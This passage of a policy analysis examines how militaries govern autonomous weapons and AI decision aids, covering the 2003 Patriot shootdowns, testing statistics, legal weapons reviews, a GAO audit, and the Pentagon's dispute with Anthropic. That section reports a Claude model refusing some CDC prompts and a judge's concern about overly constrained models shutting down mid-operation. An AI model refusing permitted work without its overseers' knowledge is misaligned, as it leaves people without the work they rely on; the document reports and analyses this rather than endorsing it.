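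His three-vehicle rule, under which the munitions would attack only if all three vehicles in a group were labeled "hostile", may also help less than it seems to. If the errors were independent, a harmless group would get three wrong labels only once in 8,000 times. But three trucks in an aid convoy may be the same model, in the same light, under the same kind of tarpaulin. If the classifier gets the first one wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too.

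### Why a confidence score is not reasonable certainty

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US soldiers and marines carried a card that defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Anyone without positive identification had to ask the next higher commander, according to the card's text in Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*. An engineer might try to turn "reasonable certainty" into a rule that the munition may attack when its confidence score exceeds 95%.

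A vehicle that scores 95% may be much less likely than that to be hostile. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on test images in which half the vehicles were hostile, and 95% of the vehicles scoring 95% were hostile, which is odds of 19 to 1. On the supply route, only one vehicle in 20 is hostile, so the odds before classification are 19 to 1 against. Combining the two gives even odds, so a vehicle shown on the screen as 95% would be as likely to be harmless as hostile.

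Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix of traffic, but on an enemy road they usually have to guess, and the mix changes when refugees start to move. An enemy can also paint or disguise vehicles to fool the classifier, which a score based on ordinary images doesn't measure.

Even a perfectly calibrated score estimates only whether an object belongs to a category, such as military trucks. The card requires a soldier to decide whether this particular object is a legitimate target, and a military truck full of wounded soldiers is not. A soldier in doubt could also call a superior, but a munition that has lost its radio link can only hold fire or guess, so the order would have to require it to hold fire.

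The 2003 definition contains no percentage either. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) observes that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as one threshold, the point where the attacker is "certain enough", and offers a different framework. Deveraux argues on practical grounds against a single threshold. He would demand high certainty for a planned attack where civilians may be present, and less when the enemy is about to overrun a position. A munition with one fixed cutoff could not make that distinction, so someone would have to set a cutoff for each situation and decide who may change it.

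That person would in effect be writing rules of engagement, with conflicting guidance from superiors. In March 2026 Hegseth promised that "No stupid rules of engagement" would affect the Iran campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), while Admiral Cooper's memo reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians. An officer can try to follow both, but a technician who has to enter a false-alarm limit needs a signed order that specifies the number.

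### Who should write the doctrine

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to put an organization in charge of doctrine and training now, even if it later moves the job elsewhere. For the Army, he suggests the centres that train its artillery and aviation forces. Two more candidates have appeared since he wrote. One is the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which an October 1 memo ordered the Army's vice chief of staff to set up, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The other is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as a way to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services.

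When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said the new technology had "enormous implications" for doctrine, among other things. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth gave a team called Project Agincourt a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who came from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief whose responsibilities include "the realities of employment in combat".

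Their memo of November 30, which Vincent obtained, sets three near-term deadlines:

- December 4: send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics
- December 31: confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers
- January 7: nominate a commander

The career fields could form the basis for Deveraux's certification, but no deadline covers who may release an autonomous weapon, or within what limits. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned capabilities and deliver combat power at a favourable cost. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser wrote in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they plan to measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a fielded solution.

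An organisation that measures itself by speed has a reason to write permissive doctrine. It will also probably know more than anyone else about how these weapons behave in use, so excluding it from the drafting would be a mistake. The new command could draft the doctrine and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could approve it, since the directive already makes him responsible for joint employment concepts.

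Doctrine, however, guides commanders without binding them, so it cannot settle whether they have the authority to use an autonomous system. A brigade needs an order specifying whether it may let a munition find and attack targets on its own, and if so where, for how long and at what risk of error. The defense secretary approves the Standing Rules of Engagement and could add a measure on autonomous attacks without waiting for Congress or the new command.

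## Concepts of operations and use outside the approved conditions

An order that lets a brigade launch munitions that find their own targets depends on assumptions about how the brigade will fight. The concept of operations records those assumptions, and officials approve the weapon for use in the conditions it describes. If the fighting turns out differently, the approval may remain formally valid even though the reasons for it no longer apply.

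### What a concept of operations takes for granted

The concept of operations for an air-defence battery assumes a crew with a certain training, terrain that gives the radar enough range, and a threat of a particular kind and size. It also assumes communications through which the crew can learn what else is in the air, and a tempo, meaning how many decisions the crew will face and how long it will have for each. These assumptions justify the design. If planners expect dozens of missiles at once and few friendly aircraft, they have good reason to automate most of the work.

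The effect of one assumption failing also depends on whether the others hold. A crew can manage a poor radio link or a crowded sky alone, but it may not manage both at once.

Several kinds of change can take a system outside its approved conditions:

- **A new theatre** brings different terrain, enemies and bystanders.
- **A software update** can change what the system detects or how it reacts, even if its crew and mission stay the same.
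- **A lost data link** deprives the crew of information, or of the means to stop a weapon.
- **A switch of mode** moves decisions from the crew to the machine, as when a ship's gun goes to automatic.
- **A new task** keeps the same equipment in the same place but gives it a different job.

Directive 3000.09 requires substantially modified weapons to be reviewed again. This helps when a weapon is updated, but not when it loses a radio link, because the weapon itself has not been modified. A concept of operations is also not always binding, so a crew may have no instruction to stop, or even to tell anyone, when one of the concept's assumptions fails.

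### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery picked it up on radar, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

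The Patriot's computer recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators found the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed, but listed the rules as a contributing factor because they did not stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing on it. Training was another factor, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,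 and practised against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Register (2004) reported that on April 2 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had fired automatically after an officer ordered launchers brought to "ready".

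The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined how the Patriot performed in the war as a whole. The Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no air-defence role, although it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But the board judged that the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for a war in which those nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft.

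The two shootdowns amount to one in 20,500 of the 41,000 sorties, which sounds very low, but they were 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements, the other nine of which were against missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18% share and called it unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. An approval based on expected performance in a heavy attack was therefore weak evidence of how safe the system would be in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

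### Which failures a reader could have found beforehand

| Assumption | What happened | Could a check of documents have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The missile could be any anti-radiation type in the world | Iraq posed a narrower threat, and a landing Tornado fitted the broad criteria | Yes, by comparing the criteria with intelligence on Iraq |
| Missile attacks would be heavy | Nine missiles came, among 41,000 friendly sorties | Partly, by comparing the operating protocol with the air plan |
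| Friendly aircraft would answer an IFF challenge | The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly | Yes, from the results of earlier exercises |
| Aircraft could return safely by the published route | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions and fields of fire | Yes, by plotting both on one map |
| The crew would see the wider air picture | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Only the lack of a rule for working without it |
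| The crew would have the backup IFF codes | Nobody had loaded them | No; someone had to check at the battery |
| A pilot would know if his IFF had failed | The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about | Probably not without an engineering study |

The failures also compounded one another. The battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring unit, and the British board thought this might have made it harder to get the backup codes. With those codes, the crew might have identified the Tornado despite the fault in its encrypted IFF.

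Even where a document check would have found the problem, the person who found it would still have needed the authority to withhold approval or change the firing rules. Many exercises had already exposed the weakness in the encrypted IFF, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve" to produce a fix. The same applies to training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that put the focus on ballistic missiles at 12 years, long enough for some of the skills needed to track other aircraft to have atrophied.

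Fatal assumptions are easy to pick out afterwards, but any war plan contains hundreds of assumptions that turn out not to matter. Caution was risky too, because the coalition feared chemical warheads and wanted to hit missiles at high altitude, and a rule that slowed every shot could have let one through. Even so, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The most useful checks in the table take little effort, since they mostly involve comparing two existing documents. Planners could have asked what a battery should do about an aircraft that did not answer, even without predicting the Tornado's particular fault.

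### A system with no stated job

An inspector could have compared the Patriot's rules with its assigned role, but a large language model comes without an assigned role. Anthropic's Claude can summarise documents, write code or analyse intelligence, and with access to other software it can carry out a series of steps by itself. US defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, including in the campaign against Iran.

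A language model may be given a new task in one typed sentence, whereas a weapon usually needs a modification, a contract or at least an order, any of which can prompt a review. Suppose a headquarters has approved a model for summarising reports. A captain uses it to summarise reports on 200 sites, then asks it to rank the sites for attack. This changes the concept of operations, but the software, the user and the building stay the same, and nothing brings the change to a reviewer's attention.

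A workable concept of operations for such a model would require separate approval for each task. For summarising reports, it might require only that the user read the originals when something looks odd. For ranking targets, it would have to set a rule on the age of the data, limit the pace, and name a person to check the result.

### The order for "any lawful use"

US policy moved the other way in January 2026. In a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He wanted models free of usage policies (suppliers' bans on certain uses) that might limit lawful military applications. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the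 risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

The phrase "any lawful use" determines what a supplier may forbid, but not what a commander may do with the model or under what conditions. The lawfulness of a use is also not enough to show that the system suits the task. By both countries' accounts, the Patriot crew had complied with its rules of engagement when it shot down the Tornado.

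The memo may also conflict with existing policy. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive the reviews it requires, but the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review. A program office that wanted to skip a review could reasonably ask whether the memo or the directive applied.

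### Anthropic's two limits

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its restrictions on the department's use of Claude. The two were discussing putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and Anthropic's terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

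Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth met him on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

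Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case for the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

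Anthropic showed in court, and the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The evidence did not support the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. A deployed model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for operations. But an unchanged model can still end up outside its approved conditions, because the conditions in which it is used can change.

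### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Lin struck down one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it due process, and had not shown that it met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also blocked the wider bans. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

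The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

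On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argued the ruling would leave US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the full court acts, one designation is void and the other stands.

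The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because they applied different statutes and focused on different dangers. Lin considered whether Anthropic could or would sabotage its model. Katsas was worried about the model itself, which he called "unpredictable" at the hearing. Neither judge had to decide who should set limits on military AI.

### The clause against vendor control

While the lawsuits were under way, the White House made the government's position general policy in a June memorandum, NSPM-11. Under the memorandum, national security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House blamed the previous administration's policy for dangerous dependence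 on single vendors.

Agencies are to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with Trump's national security AI memorandum, with waivers of up to a year, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the memorandum's demand on companies as no "kill switches".

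The clause covers some of the ways a supplier can restrict a model more clearly than others. It plainly forbids a remote off switch, which Anthropic did not have. It is debatable whether contract terms such as Anthropic's usage policy gave the company a "capability to prevent use" of Claude, since they could not physically prevent anything.

The third way is training. A model may refuse a request because its maker trained it to, without anyone at the company stepping in at the time. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The clause seems satisfied if the Pentagon knows about such a refusal and accepts the model anyway, but not if a staff officer first discovers it during an attack, because the government then neither knew about it nor approved it. Someone therefore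 has to find out what a model will refuse to do before it is fielded, and the concept of operations has to include instructions for users when it refuses.

The clause should help with software updates by preventing a supplier from quietly replacing a model that a headquarters relies on. It could also delay repairs, because a company that discovers a dangerous fault needs approval before it changes anything, and the clause sets no deadline for an answer. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models pushes officials to approve replacements quickly, which leaves less time to check whether a new model suits each task the old one did.

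### Who should set the limits

Supporters of Anthropic's position can argue that its terms filled a gap in public rules. Amodei argued something close to this about surveillance. For weapons, the case is mixed. The Pentagon had already decided, in Directive 3000.09, to permit autonomous weapons after senior review, and Anthropic's ban overrode that permission. But the general permission does not establish that a particular language model is reliable enough to select targets, and the company that trained the model has evidence about its reliability that the Pentagon may lack. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

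The government's reply is about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a technology that a mission depends on. Neither voters nor Congress can dismiss a company's chief executive, although voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general. Suppliers' terms also differ, so a unit's limits would depend on which model it had bought.

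According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if an exception did require a phone call, a crew with a minute to decide could not get one in time.

The government is right that it, rather than its suppliers, should set the rules on the use of force. A private contract is poorly suited to setting them, particularly when the company cannot see whether anyone is breaking them. But the government's position depends on it actually writing those rules. Removing a supplier's limit leaves a policy gap wherever no order covers the same use, and "any lawful use" removes such limits across all suppliers at once.

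In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This was close to adopting both of Anthropic's limits as the department's own wishes. But a spokesman's statement is not binding, and the directive allows the kind of weapons he said the department did not want. If Hegseth had put Parnell's words into an order, the Pentagon would have had its own rule and much less reason to fight over Anthropic's.

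Suppliers could still share what they know with commanders without having a veto. An aircraft maker publishes a maximum safe speed, and an air force that exceeds it does so knowingly. An AI company could likewise list the tasks it considers its model unfit for. A named official could then accept each warning or override it in writing before anyone uses the model for that task.

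## Reviews, tests and incident reporting

Armed forces run their own checks on AI systems before fielding them, in addition to considering any warnings from the supplier. Lawyers review weapons, engineers and crews test them, and the Pentagon expects AI programs to follow "responsible AI" guidelines. Each check can catch problems that the others miss.

| Check | Question | Problems it can catch | Problems it tends to miss |
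|---|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Can a force use this lawfully? | A banned weapon, or one that nobody can aim at a military target | Unlawful use of a lawful weapon |
| Verification | Did engineers build what the specification describes? | Coding errors, missing functions | A bad specification |
| Validation | Does the system suit its job? | Criteria too broad for the actual threat | Conditions that nobody thought to include |
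| Operational testing | Can an ordinary crew use it in realistic conditions? | Confusing controls, poor training, weakness to jamming | Rare failures |
| Responsible-AI assessment | Has the program planned for bias, monitoring and shutdown? | A missing plan, or nobody in charge of it | A plan that fails in practice |

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show the difference between verification and validation. The computer may have applied its criteria for recognising missiles exactly as specified, in which case verification would have found nothing wrong. Validation would have checked whether criteria based on missiles from around the world suited a war against Iraq.

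### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but it prescribes no procedure for these reviews and does not require states to publish them.

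The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, and the lawyers must consider domestic law as well as the law of war. Unlike Article 36, Directive 3000.09 does not mention methods of warfare.

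Reviewers look at a weapon's normal, intended use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. The last is hard to judge when the weapon finds its own targets. A classifier whose "hostile" labels are wrong half the time on Deveraux's supply route would do much better on a road with more enemy traffic. A lawyer could reasonably approve the same munition for one road and reject it for the other, so the approval should state the conditions it covers. The lawyer also needs test results, but the directive calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development, when few results exist.

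### Is a decision aid a "means or method of warfare"?

Weapons lawyers may never see the software that nominates targets. The directive requires legal review only for weapon systems, and a program on a headquarters server is probably not one. Whether Article 36 requires a review depends on what "means or method of warfare" includes.

One argument against a review is that "means of warfare" ordinarily refers to things that do harm, and armed forces do not ask weapons lawyers to approve maps or binoculars. An officer can reject any target on a ranked list, so the software has no fixed effect that a lawyer could declare unlawful, and the law already requires the officer to verify the target. The workload could also be enormous, because a rule covering every program that influences an attack would extend to weather forecasts. Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according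 to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office.

However, Article 36 lists means and methods separately from weapons, so those words ought to cover more than weapons themselves. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross takes them to include the way a force uses its weapons. Using software to rank 1,000 targets and then sending missiles to their coordinates could fit that description. The software would go through legal review if it ran inside a missile battery's fire-control computer, and moving it to a server does not reduce its influence on what the missiles hit. If lawyers review only the missile, they can approve it for hitting its coordinates accurately while nobody examines how the staff and the software choose those coordinates.

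Few governments publish their reviews, so it is hard to tell how they handle decision aids. A 2011 US Air Force instruction is a rough precedent. It extended legal review to cyber capabilities meant to disrupt or destroy an adversary's systems or data, but excluded tools that only gave access for collecting information. By analogy, most decision aids would be exempt from review, because they only produce information. But the instruction also shows that a service can order reviews of software without first settling whether the software is a weapon.

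Legal review makes most sense for software that picks or ranks specific targets when the approving officer cannot independently check the results in the time available. The software then largely determines what the force attacks. This test would exclude weather forecasting software and programs that draw boxes on live video that an analyst can see. A defence ministry could order such reviews without waiting for agreement on the treaty's wording.

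A review would probably not have found the outdated record behind the strike in Minab, because lawyers would have examined the software and not every entry in its database. But it might have prompted someone to ask whether the software warned users about old records. Officials still disagree about whether it did.

### What tests can show

The directive's testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it. Testers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, check that it can survive cyberattacks, and look for unexpected behaviour. The rules do not cover decision aids that are separate from any weapon.

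The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement but gives no number. Putting a number on it shows how little testing can establish about rare errors. If a weapon makes a mistake with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a simple rule for 95% confidence:

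highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without an error

A munition that completes 300 trials without attacking a wrong target could still attack a wrong target once in every 100 uses. In 2003 the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties. To show before the war that the rate would be lower than that, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war. Simulation can supply that many flights, and the directive encourages it, but a simulation includes a fault, such as a faulty IFF on a Tornado, only if somebody thought to add it.

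### When an update should reopen a review

The directive has separate triggers for new tests, a new legal review and a new senior review. The table applies them to five changes, assuming that the weapon's autonomous use is not exempt from senior review.

| Change | New tests | Legal review | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix to a display | Yes, to check that safety features still work | Unclear, because "modification" has no minimum size | No |
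| Retrained target recognition, same targets | Yes | Probably | Only if the algorithm "substantially" differs |
| New kind of target | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| New mode that selects targets without an operator | Yes, possibly of the whole system | Yes | Yes |
| Same software in a new theatre | If monitoring shows a need | Apparently not | Unclear, because the clause covers "modified versions" |

A move to a new theatre is the easiest of these changes to miss. Regional commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval, so taking it somewhere very different may already breach the directive. But no clause requires anyone to compare the two places before the weapon is switched on.

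Retraining can also change a weapon's behavior more than its test scores show. Two versions of a classifier that are each 95% accurate can classify as many as 10% of vehicles differently if they make their mistakes on different vehicles. Engineers could run both versions on the same recorded scenes and list every case in which only the new one would attack. Testers would examine each case and bring in lawyers if any involved people or a kind of target that the last review had not considered. This test would be more precise than "substantially differ", and lawyers would not have to reopen their review for every patch.

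### Cuts to the operational testing office

Some of the directive's rules on testing updates apply only "as directed by" the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. The director's office independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including one over malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year and ended contractor support within seven days. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. A government-wide pause on layoffs began in November, and staffing partly recovered.

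Lawmakers from both chambers expressed concern in a non-binding statement accompanying a defence spending bill, ArcaMax reported. The defence act for fiscal 2026 does legally require the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees told Hegseth that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

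GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some remaining staff had to cover programs outside their expertise. The list of programs the office oversees shrank from 265 to 173, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. That left nearly six programs for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts. The comparison is rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel.

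The office's list includes only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The directive's testing rules would still apply to an autonomous drone on the fast track, but the service that wanted the drone might be the only one judging the results. Outsiders have also lost a source of information, because the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, according to Warren and her colleagues.

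### The 2026 audit of responsible AI

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 memo. A 2022 plan divided the work of implementing them into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort." GAO's audit of this work, published on October 14, 2026, provides the clearest public example of existing rules that people do not consistently apply.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results of the survey, which ran from June to August 2025:

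- four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said that someone would
- six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not
- nine organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to

The four offices that had found no risks may be more worrying than the six that had found some, because identifying a risk is usually a good sign. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why these offices had found none. GAO also cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department.

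The department's AI office had too few people to help. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That is one person for every 126 of the 378 known uses of AI. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks (45%) were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still had no charter when GAO reported.

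Some of the failures seem to have practical causes. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the plan while the council was not meeting. Giving these programs staff and tools would probably help more than having an inspector penalise them for ignoring the guidelines.

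The guidelines are not equally binding on every program. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan. A targeting program that does not follow the plan therefore violates a binding rule if it is part of a weapon, but may only depart from advice if it runs on an analyst's computer. Someone would have to turn that advice into an order before it could be enforced.

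GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had implemented neither by October 22. A charter should be easy to write, but staffing is harder because AI officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

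The Pentagon may not act even on recommendations it agrees with. In an earlier report on weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. By August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13, according to Senator Warren's office.

The AI office's policy branch is already looking for policy gaps by running what GAO calls "sandboxes", in which officials from several agencies compare particular uses of AI with existing policy.

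### What near misses reveal

Comparing documents cannot show how people understand them. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, which they took to mean they could descend. Controllers expected pilots to keep clear of the terrain themselves. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

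Pilots and controllers understood the words in the procedures differently, as the near miss showed. Each group thought the words were clear, so even a careful reader could have missed the problem.

Since 1976 the US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential accounts of safety incidents. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Its staff remove identifying details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

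Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding but does not give operators a protected way to report a near miss. Armed forces hold after-action reviews, which Persi Paoli and Afina list among existing military tools for governing the use of technology. But a review inside one brigade does little to help another brigade with the same weapon unless someone collects and shares the results, as the repository in Senator Kelly's bill would do.

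Operators should state on the report form which instruction they were following, so that reviewers can find policy gaps. If two crews cite different orders for the same situation, the orders probably conflict. If neither crew can name an order, there may not be one, or it may never have reached them. A crew may also cite the right order but explain that nobody has time to follow it, which is hard to learn from reading the order.

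Near misses also provide evidence sooner than accidents do. Suppose a battery fires on one in every 20 friendly aircraft it mistakes for missiles. If crews report each mistake, the pattern will probably be visible before anyone dies.

Voluntary reports cannot measure how often errors happen, because a unit that files many may just be more honest than others. A military reporting system would also need to keep most reports secret, because an enemy could use them to learn how to fool the weapon, and it could not offer immunity for suspected war crimes.

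Somebody also has to act on the reports. Exercises had exposed the weakness in the encrypted IFF long before the Tornado was lost, and an analyst recorded changes at the Minab site in 2019, but neither warning led to a fix. A reporting office would need a deadline for answering each report and the power to suspend a system's use while it investigates.

Operators can report only the errors they notice. The officers who approved the Minab strike apparently did not know that the building was a school, so they had nothing to report. To catch an error like that before a strike, someone has to check a sample of approved targets against recent imagery, even when nobody has reported a problem.

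## How British, Australian, NATO and international rules treat the same systems

The US rules that bind program offices mostly cover weapons, so software that nominates targets is often subject only to non-binding guidance. Britain chose a much wider scope in 2024. The texts from Australia, NATO and the UN are broader than the US rules but narrower than Britain's.

### Britain's rulebook for all defence AI

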